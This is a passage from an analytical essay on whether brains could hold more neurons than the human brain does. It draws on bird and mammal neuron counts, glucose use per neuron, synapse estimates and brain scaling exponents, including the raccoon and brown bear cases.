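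Barton and Barrett draw a more radical conclusion from the variety of animal minds. They argue that brains don't separate thinking from sensing and moving, although researchers usually do when they look for general abilities such as planning and self-control in every species. In humans, areas of the cortex that process vision also take part in attention, working memory and handling numbers. These areas have expanded much more than the primary visual cortex. A macaque's primary visual cortex is about half the size of a human's, but its later visual areas are only 14 per cent of the size of ours. If thinking depends this closely on an animal's senses and body, then crows, wrasses and apes are clever in different ways, and there is no single ranking of their intelligence for neuron counts to predict.

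They also point out how much the usual ranking of intelligence relies on humans as its standard. Researchers call crows "feathered apes", for example, but never describe apes by comparing them to crows. The same objection applies to the arguments for a limit, because Dicke and Roth judge their measure of processing capacity by how well it reproduces such a ranking. The objection is weaker for close relatives. Humans and chimpanzees have similar senses, hands and brain plans, so it makes sense to ask what a larger brain of the same type would do.

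### Going beyond the human count

Predictions about brains with more than the human total of 86 billion neurons depend largely on which species we extrapolate from. Humans have about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees and can do a great many things that chimpanzees cannot. Chimpanzees have six times as many pallial neurons as ravens but score almost the same on the tests given to both. A primate with 40 billion cortical neurons might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of chimpanzees if we extrapolate from the first comparison, or no cleverer than humans if we extrapolate from the second.

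Neither extrapolation is reliable. Language and culture account for an unknown part of the human lead over chimpanzees. Ravens and chimpanzees have differently built brains, and the tests they took barely distinguish baboons from apes. Comparisons within one kind of brain are a better guide, because adding neurons to a human brain under the primate rule would keep the design roughly the same. The bird and guppy results suggest that extra neurons help when the design is similar. But in primates, the most relevant group, Caspar and colleagues consider the evidence for a strong effect of neuron number ambiguous.

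The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. AI Impacts estimated from its earlier analysis of laboratory tests on primates that one species needs about twice as many neurons as another before their scores reliably differ. A primate with twice the human count would be only just past that threshold. The existing studies also don't show whether the benefit of each added neuron stays constant or shrinks as brains grow, because no tested animal has more cortical neurons than a human and the bird data stop at three billion in the whole brain. The link makes some gain from extra neurons likely in a brain of the human type, but it is too weak to distinguish a large gain from the very small one that models of wiring predict for brains two or three times the human size.

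## What small, densely packed neurons cost

Parrots and songbirds fit about twice as many neurons into a gram of brain as primates do. This suggests that mammalian brains could do more in the same space only if a small neuron does about as much work as a large one, and if an animal can supply the energy that densely packed neurons use. Researchers have estimated how much energy neurons use in six mammals and one bird. The work a neuron does is harder to measure, and there is little evidence for birds.

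### A fixed energy budget in mammals

A large neuron has more membrane to keep electrically charged than a small one, so biologists expected it to use more energy. Herculano-Houzel tested this in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* with published data on six mammal species. She took glucose use per gram of brain, measured in awake animals, from Karbowski (2007), *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, which had collected the figures from older studies. For each species, she multiplied this by brain mass and divided by the number of neurons to get the average glucose use per neuron. The amounts are in micromoles, and a micromole of glucose weighs 0.18 milligrams.

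| Species | Neurons per milligram | Glucose per gram of brain per minute (µmol) | Glucose per billion neurons per minute (µmol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 170,400 | 0.89 | 5.2 |
| Rat | 111,100 | 0.68 | 6.1 |
| Squirrel | 85,200 | 0.60 | 7.1 |
| Macaque | 73,000 | 0.36 | 4.9 |
| Baboon | 73,300 | 0.44 | 6.0 |
| Human | 57,000 | 0.31 | 5.4 |

The number of neurons varies 1,200-fold across these species, but glucose use per neuron varies only 1.4-fold. It averages 5.79 micromoles a minute per billion neurons, which gives the 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons used in the feeding model. Glucose use per gram of tissue rises almost exactly in proportion to neuron density.

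If this rule holds, packing neurons more tightly saves space but no energy. A gram of mammalian brain with twice as many neurons would use twice as much energy. Children's energy needs would rise by the largest proportion. Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, puts the human brain's share of resting energy at around 20 per cent in adults but more than 65 per cent at the age of four or five. If a child of that age had twice as many neurons, each using the same amount of energy, the child's resting energy needs would rise by about two-thirds.

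A large neuron can use no more energy than a small one by signalling less often, because signalling uses most of the energy. Herculano-Houzel cites an estimate that nearly 80 per cent is used to pass signals between neurons and only 13 per cent to keep the resting membrane charged. *Allometric scaling of brain activity explained by avalanche criticality* (Simões, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) cites average firing rates for excitatory cortical neurons of about 4.3 signals a second in awake rats and 1.15 in humans. If neurons in both species use the same amount of energy on firing, each human signal can use about 3.7 times as much as a rat's. Human signals do use more energy, because human neurons have longer branches and more synapses.

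Simões and colleagues doubt that energy is the main reason for the lower rate. In their simulations, activity spreads through a network in cascades, and larger networks fire less per neuron whatever their energy supply. Total firing grew as the number of neurons to the power 0.37 to 0.46. This only loosely matches their estimates for real cortex, which are 0.76 in rodents and 0.86 in primates. Those estimates were derived from glucose use, so they aren't independent evidence of why the neurons fire less.

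### How fixed the budget is

Six species are a small sample for a general law, and the three rodents don't fit it well. From mouse to rat to squirrel, neuron density falls by half while energy use per neuron rises by 36 per cent, as biologists would expect if larger neurons use more energy. Herculano-Houzel found no significant correlation between energy use per neuron and density across all six species (P = 0.57), but with so few species only a very strong trend would have been significant. Three rodents are also too few to show that larger neurons use more energy.

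Karbowski's data also suggest that, in some groups, brains with more neurons may use more energy per neuron. Karbowski found that the brain's energy use grows as its volume to the power 0.86. Combined with the scaling exponents for neurons and brain mass, this implies that energy use grows as the number of neurons to the power 0.97 in primates and 1.11 in other mammals. Energy use per neuron would then stay nearly constant in primates, but in other mammals it would be about 1.7 times higher in a brain with a hundred times as many neurons.

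Oxygen use should track glucose use, but the two measures do not always agree. A macaque neuron uses 18 per cent less glucose than a baboon neuron but 77 per cent more oxygen. The measurements came from different laboratories and different animals, and a disagreement this large means that differences of 30 or 40 per cent between species may be error.

Energy use per neuron also differs greatly between parts of the brain. A billion cortical neurons use about 15 micromoles of glucose a minute, while a billion neurons in the cerebellum use about 0.87. According to *From fossils to mind*, the human cerebellum has four times as many neurons as the cortex but uses only about 10 per cent of the brain's energy, while the cortex uses nearly 60 per cent.

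The whole-brain average for energy use per neuron gives a good estimate only for mammals with the usual four cerebellar neurons for each cortical one. For the elephant's 257 billion neurons, it gives about 1,540 kilocalories a day. At the separate rates for cortex and cerebellum, those two parts would use only about 310 kilocalories a day.

There is good evidence that energy use per neuron is constant across primates, whose neurons vary little in size. There is weaker evidence that a neuron's size makes no difference to its energy use, which is the claim that matters for dense packing.

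### Glucose use in pigeons

In 2019, AI Impacts thought that the fixed energy budget per neuron probably applied to birds too, because birds and mammals share many types of brain cell. Kaya von Eugen, Onur Güntürkün and colleagues tested this in pigeons and found that pigeon neurons use much less energy than mammalian neurons.

*Clever birds have cheap neurons* (Ruhr-Universität Bochum, 2022) describes the use of positron emission tomography, which detects a radioactive tracer inside the body. According to Scientific American, the team injected the tracer into ten pigeons and took blood samples. They scanned birds both awake and under anaesthetic. The team used the 2016 neuron counts to convert glucose per gram to glucose per neuron.

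An awake pigeon's brain used 27.29 ± 1.57 micromoles of glucose per 100 grams a minute, according to *Bird neurons use three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* (2022). That is slightly less per gram than the human brain uses, although small brains normally use far more per gram than large ones. Pigeon neurons used roughly 1.9 micromoles a minute per billion neurons, about a third as much as mammalian neurons use on average.

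Von Eugen expected small neurons to use less glucose but thought the gap was too large for size alone to explain. A comparison with mice supports this. The pigeon figures imply about 140,000 neurons per milligram, a little below the mouse's density, so pigeon neurons are probably no smaller than mouse neurons. Yet a mouse neuron uses 2.7 times as much glucose as a pigeon neuron.

The researchers also suggest that birds' higher body temperature helps their neurons use less energy. Warmth makes the channels in a neuron's membrane open and close faster, so less sodium enters with each electrical signal and the cell uses less energy pumping it out. This probably saves little. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that neurons let in only about 25 per cent more sodium than the theoretical minimum, so removing all the excess would cut the energy used per signal by a fifth. By standard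 estimates these signals take nearly half of a neuron's energy, so the total saving would be about 10 per cent, while the gap to explain is about 67 per cent. Von Eugen also pointed to the layout of bird brains, and Güntürkün thinks that unknown factors also contribute.

Measurement error may partly explain the pigeon result. The tracer is a modified glucose that cells take in but cannot fully break down, so in mammals it builds up where cells use the most glucose. *Rapid 18F-FDG Uptake in Brain of Awake, Behaving Rat and Anesthetized Chicken* reports that its concentration fell markedly in the brains of awake chickens, and that other studies found it left the brains of starlings and crows very quickly. If it also leaves a pigeon's brain quickly, a scan can underestimate how much energy the brain uses. Researchers can use blood samples to model how the tracer moves between blood and brain,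 which should reduce this error. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement in a parrot or a crow, the birds that matter most here.

### What a macaw's neurons would cost

The blue-and-yellow macaw has 3.14 billion neurons. At the average mammalian rate of energy use per neuron, they would use about 19 kilocalories a day, the same as a squirrel monkey's neurons. At the pigeon's rate, they would use about 6 kilocalories a day.

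Both figures are probably too low, because a parrot has a larger share of its neurons in the pallium, where each neuron uses more energy, at least in mammals. At the average proportions for parrots, a macaw would have about 1.7 billion neurons in its pallium and 1.1 billion in its cerebellum. The last two rows of the table use separate rates for the pallium and cerebellum and leave out the rest of the brain. The final column compares each energy estimate with the 70 kilocalories a day that Kleiber's law gives for a mammal weighing one kilogram, about the weight of a macaw.

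| Assumption | Energy for the macaw's neurons (kcal a day) | Share of resting needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mammalian average for every neuron | 19 | 27% |
| A third of that, as in pigeons | 6 | 9% |
| Mammalian rates for pallium and cerebellum | 28 | 40% |
| A third of those rates | 9 | 13% |

Kleiber's law also implies that a 70-kilogram human's brain uses about 30 per cent of the body's resting energy. The macaw's shares are rough because the law describes mammals, and a bird may use more energy at rest. But if macaw neurons used as much energy as mammalian ones, the macaw's brain would use at least about as large a share of its energy as a human's does. The pigeon rate makes it much easier to explain how a macaw can fuel so many neurons.

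Food may have limited the brains of apes, so neurons that use less energy would matter as much to them as denser ones. But it isn't clear that a mammal could have such neurons. Neurons use most of their energy for signalling, so a bird neuron that uses a third as much glucose as a mammal's may signal only about a third as much. Glucose measurements can't distinguish greater efficiency from less signalling.

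### Dendrites and synapses in human and mouse neurons

A neuron with longer dendrites and more synapses can combine signals from more sources, so neuron count alone is an incomplete measure of what a piece of brain can do.

*Of mice and men*, the most detailed recent comparison of human and mouse cells, reports that human temporal cortex has about a fifth of the mouse's neuron density. A neuron's nearest neighbour is about 19 micrometres away in humans and 11 in mice. The larger size of human neurons partly makes up for their lower density. Human pyramidal cells have on average 11.6 millimetres of dendrite, compared with 5.5 in mice, and most of the extra branches are near the cell body.

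A cubic millimetre of cortex contains an estimated 1,340 metres of dendrite in humans and 1,240 in mice. If that is right, a cubic millimetre of human cortex divides about the same length of input wiring among a fifth as many neurons.

The number of synapses per neuron is much less certain. One way to estimate it is to divide the density of synapses by the density of neurons. *Of mice and men* cites 1.18 billion synapses per cubic millimetre in humans and 2.66 billion in mice. Another way is to multiply the number of synapses per micrometre of dendrite, which the same paper gives as 0.88 in humans and 2.15 in mice, by the length of dendrite per neuron. A third estimate, for humans, uses the density that *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* cites for one layer of the temporal cortex, 0.49 billion synapses per cubic millimetre.

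| Method | Synapses per human neuron | Synapses per mouse neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses per cubic millimetre divided by neurons | 46,000 | 19,000 |
| Dendrite length times synapses per micrometre | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Electron microscopy density divided by neurons | 19,000 | no matching figure |

So a human neuron may have more than twice as many synapses as a mouse neuron or slightly fewer. The second method probably undercounts in humans, because researchers trace the cells in pieces of tissue where long branches can be cut off. The traced human cells account for less than a quarter of the dendrite the tissue is supposed to contain. But the first method may overcount. The researchers calculated the 1,340 metres of dendrite from 1.18 billion synapses, and using the electron microscopy density instead would reduce the length to about 560 metres, less than half the mouse's. The claim that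 both species fill the same volume with the same amount of dendrite depends on which synapse count is right.

### How many other cells a neuron listens to

Several of a neuron's synapses can come from the same cell, so it can have fewer distinct inputs than synapses. *Of mice and men* estimated the number of distinct inputs with a computer model. The model placed digital copies of real neurons at the densities found in each species and identified places where an axon passed within two micrometres of a dendrite. It then kept enough of these contacts, chosen at random, to make 4 per cent of all possible connections.

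In the model, a human pyramidal cell received signals from 538 other pyramidal cells on average, and a mouse one from 712. The researchers set the same connection percentage for both species, so the averages mostly reflect how many cells each model contained and aren't evidence that mouse neurons have more inputs.

The pattern of connections is more informative. The human network had about three times as many groups in which every cell was connected to every other as the mouse network did, and its largest groups were bigger. When the researchers replaced the human dendrites with mouse dendrites stretched to human length, the pyramidal cells' pattern returned to roughly the mouse level. In the model, then, the difference depends on how human dendrites branch as well as how long they are.

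The researchers also calculated that a dendrite with more complex branching could store more combinations of inputs. But nobody has measured these networks in living tissue, and they say it is still unclear how more complex cells would improve a brain's computing.

Mahon's review finds that in most mammals with large brains, not only humans, dendrites grow longer and carry more spines, the small protrusions where many synapses form. The main types of pyramidal cell and their electrical properties are much the same across marsupial and placental mammals. Neuron density falls in large mammalian brains, but the neurons tend to be more complex, so counting neurons alone may exaggerate what those brains lose to lower density.

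### Synapse counts in birds

Synapse counts for birds are scarce. The 2023 review *Connectomes* lists only one bird brain map, which shows the fibre tracts between regions of the pigeon's forebrain but not individual synapses. Two more detailed studies cover small parts of the zebra finch's brain, and both concern circuits for song.

Kornfeld, Benezra and colleagues (2017), in *EM connectomics reveals axonal target variation in a sequence-generating network*, studied one type of pallial neuron that controls the timing of song. They traced 15 whole cells under a light microscope and used electron microscopy to count the synapses on stretches of dendrite. Each cell had about 3.2 millimetres of dendrite and 1,930 synapses, about a sixth of the number of synapses that the same kind of calculation gives for the mouse. Only 41 per cent of the synapses were excitatory, whereas the share in mammalian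 cortical neurons is usually at least 80 per cent. These cells are highly specialized. Each one fires a single short burst at a fixed moment in the song or stays silent, so they are a poor guide to bird neurons in general.

Rother, Januszewski and colleagues (2025), in *The songbird basal ganglia connectome*, reconstructed a block of tissue a quarter of a millimetre wide containing 8,576 neurons and about 20 million synapses, or roughly 2,300 synapses per neuron. The tissue comes from the basal ganglia, which lie beneath the pallium, and 94 per cent of its neurons are of one type, so it isn't representative of the areas that parrots and crows use to solve problems.

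Both figures are far below those for mouse and human cortex. If they were typical of a parrot's pallium, a macaw would have about as many pallial neurons as a rhesus monkey has cortical neurons, but perhaps a sixth as many synapses. But a count from a parrot or crow might be very different.

*Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues more directly that birds need more neurons for the same computations because they lack pyramidal neurons with long fibres. AI Impacts cites work that found pyramidal cells to be common in the bird pallium, so that premise is disputed.

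### Many simple neurons or fewer complex ones

A volume of brain has room for only so many synapses. If *d* is the number of neurons in it and *k* the average number of synapses on each, the total is

$$S = d\,k$$

If the total number of synapses, *S*, cannot grow, doubling the number of neurons halves the average number of synapses per neuron. A brain with many simple neurons and one with fewer complex neurons may then be two ways of using the same space. If so, the higher neuron density of bird brains doesn't show that mammalian brains had spare capacity.

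Some of the evidence fits this view. The zebra finch block has more than twice as many neurons per cubic millimetre as mouse cortex, but fewer synapses. It has about 800 million synapses per cubic millimetre, which is within the range of the human estimates. A gram of pigeon brain has about 2.5 times as many neurons as a gram of human brain but uses about as much glucose, which suggests that it doesn't do more signalling overall.

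The two designs may still differ in what they can do with the same total. Each neuron sends out one stream of signals, so more neurons can represent more things separately. Closer spacing also shortens the delays between them. A complex neuron can combine more inputs before it responds, and if its branches process some of their inputs separately, one cell may do the work of several simple ones. Nobody knows how much of one kind of capacity is equivalent to a given amount of the other.

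Behaviour rules out the strictest form of the view, that a gram of any brain can do the same amount. Ravens are cleverer than rock hyraxes, although a raven's brain weighs 14 grams and a hyrax's weighs 17. Some of the raven's advantage comes from having a larger share of its neurons in the pallium, but dense packing probably contributes too.

The comparison with primates is much closer, and it matters more for how much further brains like ours could improve. The macaw's 20-gram brain has as many neurons as the squirrel monkey's 30-gram brain, and the people AI Impacts surveyed rated the two animals' behaviour about equally. If small neurons do as much as large ones, we would expect equal ratings. If capacity depends on the amount of tissue, the monkey should have 1.5 times the macaw's capacity, a difference probably too small for such a survey to detect.

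## Whether bird packing could work in a human-sized brain

A blue-and-yellow macaw has about 151,000 neurons per milligram of brain, and a human has about 57,000. Popular versions of the argument from birds make the gap look wider. Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* gives 25,000 per milligram for humans and up to 200,000 for birds, but the human figure is close to the density of cortical grey matter alone, and the densest bird brains are also the smallest. Unless birds would keep their higher density in a brain of about 1,500 grams, it doesn't show that human brains could have held more neurons, and no bird has ever had a brain nearly that large.

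### From a macaw to 1,500 grams

The macaw's brain weighs 20.73 grams and has 3.14 billion neurons. A brain of 1,500 grams is 72 times as heavy. If a macaw's brain grew to that size with a scaling exponent of *b*, its number of neurons would be

$$N = 3.14\ \text{billion} \times \left(\frac{1500}{20.73}\right)^{1/b}$$

The table applies this formula with several exponents. The primate and non-primate exponents come from Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues. The first parrot exponent comes from comparing the macaw with the smallest parrot whose neurons Olkowicz and colleagues counted, and the second from comparing the macaw with the eastern rosella. The last column shows how much brain tissue there would be per neuron, compared with the macaw.

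| Assumption | Exponent | Neurons in 1,500 g (billions) | Tissue per neuron (macaw = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant density | 1 | 227 | 1.0 |
| Smallest to largest parrot | 1.10 | 154 | 1.5 |
| Primates | 1.130 | 139 | 1.6 |
| Rosella to macaw | 1.28 | 89 | 2.6 |
| Non-primate mammals | 1.291 | 87 | 2.6 |
| Songbirds, or galliforms | about 1.33 | about 79 | 2.9 |

At constant density the average neuron stays the same size, and with the primate exponent it grows a little. With the non-primate exponent, which describes how most mammal brains grow, it grows so much that a macaw's brain scaled up to human size would have almost exactly the human count of 86 billion neurons, losing its whole advantage over ours. The line that core land birds share with monkeys and apes also gives roughly the human count, but this is weak evidence because humans are one of the species used to fit the line.

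The figure of 139 billion is for a brain that starts as dense with neurons as a parrot's and loses density as slowly as a primate's as it grows. Nobody has found an animal with both advantages at a large size.

The exponents for birds are too uncertain to choose between these outcomes. Changing the smallest parrot in the comparison lowers the result from 154 billion to 89 billion. The galliform exponent comes from a proper fit, but its confidence interval gives a range of 53 to 123 billion. The primate exponent has a narrower interval, giving 108 to 185 billion, but it describes how primate neurons grow.

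### What long fibres would do

Whether neurons would grow depends largely on their long fibres, which have to cross a wider brain. Suppose that long fibres make up a share *f* of the macaw's brain mass, and that each neuron keeps the same number of them at the same thickness. A brain 72 times as heavy is 4.2 times as wide, so these fibres become 4.2 times as long, and the tissue per neuron grows by a factor of

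$$1 + 3.2f$$

If the macaw's brain has almost no long fibres, neuron density stays constant as the brain is scaled up, and a human-sized version has 227 billion neurons. If long fibres make up a fifth of the macaw's brain, the total is about 139 billion, the same as with the primate exponent. If they make up half, it is about 88 billion. The neuron counts aren't enough to determine which share is right.

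If, as Herculano-Houzel thinks, most neurons in these birds connect only with nearby cells, long fibres probably take up a small share of the brain. A large brain could also save space, as primate brains do, by giving a smaller proportion of its neurons long fibres. But to keep signal delays from growing, myelinated fibres would have to become 4.2 times as wide as well as 4.2 times as long. Even if long fibres made up only 1 per cent of the macaw's brain, enlarging them this much would cut the total for a human-sized brain to about 130 billion neurons.

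### Neurons in the pallium

Parrots have a much larger share of their brain neurons in the pallium than primates do. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) puts the share at 62 per cent in parrots and 19 per cent in primates. A 1,500-gram parrot brain with that 62 per cent share would have 54 billion pallial neurons, more than three times as many as the human cortex has, even if it had only 87 billion neurons in total. Another average for parrots, 55 per cent, would give 48 billion.

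A mammal couldn't reach such numbers by trading cerebellum for cortex. The human cortex, including its white matter, has about 13,000 neurons per milligram, so a 1,500-gram brain made entirely of such tissue would have only 20 billion. The cortex would have to be much denser. In small brains, a bird's pallium is denser than a primate's cortex. A rook's brain weighs the same as a marmoset's but has three times as many pallial neurons.

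The best argument for the higher figures in the table is that neuron density in the pallium of songbirds and parrots is nearly constant across brain sizes. Density across the whole brain falls as their brains get larger, partly because the cerebellum's share shrinks, and that effect would fade once the pallium made up nearly all of the brain. Whole-brain exponents measured in small birds may therefore overstate how much density would fall in a very large brain. But the evidence for a constant density comes only from small brains, where even the longest fibres are short.

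### How far the extrapolation goes beyond the data

The parrots in the sample differ 18-fold in brain mass, and the extrapolation covers another 72-fold. Güntürkün and colleagues report that the brains of crows and parrots weigh 1 to 25 grams. The ostrich has the largest brain of any living bird, at about 40 grams. The dromornithids, flightless birds that were still alive around 50,000 years ago, weighed about 600 kilograms and had brains of 123 grams. That is about a third of the mass of a chimpanzee's brain and a twelfth of a human's.

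The large flightless birds don't follow the dense rule. In the counts by Ströckens and colleagues, the ostrich's telencephalon is 16 times as heavy as a chicken's but has only about three times as many pallial neurons, which makes its density about four-fifths lower. This compares only two species, but it shows that neuron density can fall quickly as bird brains get larger. *Gaze following in Archosauria* states that ostriches and their relatives have about twice as many neurons per unit of volume as non-primate mammals. For a 40-gram brain, that would only match a primate's density. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the analysis by Kverková and colleagues, which puts birds outside the core land birds on the same line as most mammals.

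Ostriches show that a bird freed from the weight limits of flight doesn't necessarily evolve a brain with many neurons. But their lineage never had the parrots' dense packing, so they aren't evidence about whether a parrot brain would keep its neuron density if it grew to 40 grams.

The spread in the table also understates the uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the enlarged brain would follow one of the listed exponents exactly. Real species scatter around their group's line, and they scatter more the longer they have evolved separately. *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data* compared prediction methods on simulated family trees. In more than 95 per cent of the trees of living species, predictions that used a species' place in the tree were more accurate than predictions from a fitted equation alone. The uncertainty grew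 with the length of the branch separating a species from its relatives, and a parrot with a 1,500-gram brain would be at the end of a very long branch.

### The raccoon

Some mammals depart from their group's scaling rule. Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, counted neurons in eight carnivoran species, using one or two animals from each. The raccoon and the cat both have brains of about 35 grams, but the raccoon has 2.15 billion neurons and the cat has 1.22 billion. Both have a 24-gram cortex, with 438 million neurons in the raccoon's and 250 million in the cat's. The two raccoons differed, with 395 and 512 million cortical neurons.

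How unusual this is depends on the comparison. The raccoon's cerebellum has nearly twice as many neurons as expected, and its cortex has 1.75 times as many as the cat's, which fits the usual rule. For a brain of the raccoon's mass, the pooled non-primate formula predicts 1.6 billion neurons and the primate formula predicts 2.8 billion. The raccoon's count is only 40 per cent above the non-primate prediction and well short of the primate one.

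Part of the difference in the cortex may come from how the researchers preserved the brains. They pumped fixative through the raccoons' blood vessels but only soaked the cat's brain in it, which may have affected the weights. The raccoon's cortex also has 60 per cent more non-neuronal cells than the cat's, although two cortices of equal mass should have about the same number. Preservation can't explain the difference in the cerebellum, where the raccoon has 2.7 times the cat's neuron density but fewer non-neuronal cells.

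Jardim-Messeder and colleagues conclude that the raccoon's brain develops with more and smaller neurons than other carnivorans have. Its cortex has a normal thickness for its surface area, which is consistent with the tissue simply having formed with more cells. In Science News Explores' *Dog wins tally of nerve cells*, the zoologist Sarah Benson-Amram suggests that the extra neurons might belong to an enlarged area for touch, because raccoons are very dexterous. If so, they may add little to the raccoon's general intelligence.

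The raccoon shows that a non-primate mammal can pack neurons more tightly throughout its brain. But one species isn't enough to establish how neuron count changes with brain size, so we can't tell whether the advantage would last in a larger brain. A raccoon's brain enlarged to 1,500 grams under the non-primate scaling exponent would have about 40 billion neurons, less than half the human number.

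Kverková and colleagues found only a small number of shifts, but their search kept only changes that affected more than three species, so a change confined to raccoons would not have counted. Single species may often depart from the pattern of their group, even though lasting changes across whole groups are rare.

### The brown bear

The brown bear instead has fewer neurons than the rule predicts. Its cortex weighs 222 grams, nine times as much as a cat's, but has only 251 million neurons. The exponent of 1.588 that Jardim-Messeder and colleagues fitted to other non-primates predicts about a billion, four times as many. Herculano-Houzel told Science News Explores that 80 per cent of the expected neurons were missing.

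The shape of the bear's cortex suggests that it lost neurons after the brain had grown. The cortex has almost ten times the surface area that its number of neurons predicts, and it is too thin for that area. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues suggest that a large animal with an unreliable food supply can't support the expected number of cortical neurons, which use much more energy than cerebellar ones. Hibernation is another possible cause, but they found no sign of lost neurons in the grey squirrel, which they also describe as a hibernator. They could not tell whether each bear loses neurons in response to hunger or whether the loss is part of normal development.

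Their evidence that the count is right is weaker than they think. They argue that if the antibody had missed many neurons, the bear would seem to have too many non-neuronal cells, and it doesn't. But 750 million missed neurons would be only about 7 per cent of the 10 billion cells they counted as non-neuronal, an excess that would be easy to overlook. The count also comes from a single zoo animal.

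If the count is right, the bear has fewer neurons than its brain has room for. The same may be true of the naked mole-rat. Kverková and colleagues report that its telencephalon has a neuron density close to a reptile's, and that it has a low metabolic rate and struggles to keep its body temperature stable. Both cases fit the idea that energy limits neuron numbers in some mammals before space or wiring does, though neither tests it.

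### What development allows

Non-primate mammals with more neurons also have larger ones, so Herculano-Houzel and colleagues infer that development links the growth of neurons to the division of progenitors, the cells that produce them. They expect primates to differ in genes that control the size of neurons, but they don't identify any. They propose that non-neuronal cells then multiply until they match the total mass of neurons in the growing tissue, which would explain why the density of non-neuronal cells hardly varies.

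Neuron sizes in different parts of the brain seem to be partly controlled together. In most non-primate mammals, when neuron density halves outside the cortex and cerebellum, it falls to about 55 per cent of its former level in the cortex and 73 per cent in the cerebellum. Primates broke this pattern in the cortex and cerebellum but not in the rest of the brain. So the change that made primate brains different did not have to affect every part of the brain, which makes it less likely to have caused the kind of harm that Heinrich Reichert uses to explain why evolution rarely redesigns brains.

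Comparisons within species suggest that the link between the number of neurons and their size isn't rigid. According to Jardim-Messeder and colleagues, laboratory mice with more neurons in a part of the brain have smaller neurons there. *Neuronal and non-neuronal scaling across brain regions* reports the same pattern in a cross between domestic and wild chickens, where density rose strongly with neuron number. Across species, density falls as neuron number rises. Some of the within-species pattern may be an artefact, because researchers calculate density from the neuron count, so overcounting an animal's neurons also makes its tissue seem denser. Dogs didn't show the pattern. A golden retriever's cortex was almost twice as heavy as a smaller dog's but had only 46 per cent more neurons, as the usual rule predicts.

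The best-developed suggestion for birds concerns the number of neurons more than their size. *Investigation of structural and neurobiochemical differences in brains*, a study of hen breeds, cites the proposal by Olkowicz and colleagues that songbirds and parrots have more neurons because they keep producing them after hatching, as they form the circuits for learning sounds. The proposal doesn't explain why the extra neurons stay small, as they would also need to in a densely packed human-sized brain.

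Mammals may also have had little reason to evolve denser brains. AI Impacts argues that a primate, which doesn't have to stay light enough to fly, could gain neurons by growing a larger brain. The fact that large mammals lack such dense brains is therefore only weak evidence that mammals can't evolve them. A mammal might not need a new metabolism to support a denser brain, either. Caspar and colleagues point out that neuron density has changed markedly within warm-blooded groups without a notable change in how they regulate their temperature.

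However, primates are the only large group of mammals known to have greatly slowed the loss of cortical neuron density as brains get larger, in roughly 90 million years of evolution. Development permits such a change, but it seems to be either hard to evolve or seldom useful.

### How much headroom the bird counts can show

Bird counts show that brains of up to about 20 grams can hold about twice as many neurons per gram as primate brains. For a human-sized brain, the scaling exponents from birds allow anything from slightly fewer neurons than a human has to about 1.8 times as many. If density stayed constant as the brain grew, the brain would have 227 billion neurons, 2.6 times the human count, but this is an outer limit because it requires long fibres to take up almost no space. The gain in the pallium alone could be about threefold, but only if its density and its share of the brain's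 neurons did not fall in brains far larger than any living bird's.

At the mammalian rate of energy use per neuron, a brain with 139 billion neurons would use about 830 kilocalories a day, compared with 516 for a human brain, though birds' neurons may each use less.

The counts provide almost no evidence about whether primates could have kept adding neurons under their existing scaling rule, because bird brains would not show whether that rule fails beyond human brain size.

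The calculations also can't show whether the extra neurons would make an animal more intelligent. Even the 139 billion neurons in the primate calculation are only 1.6 times the human number. AI Impacts estimated that one primate species needs twice as many neurons as another before it reliably scores higher on tests.
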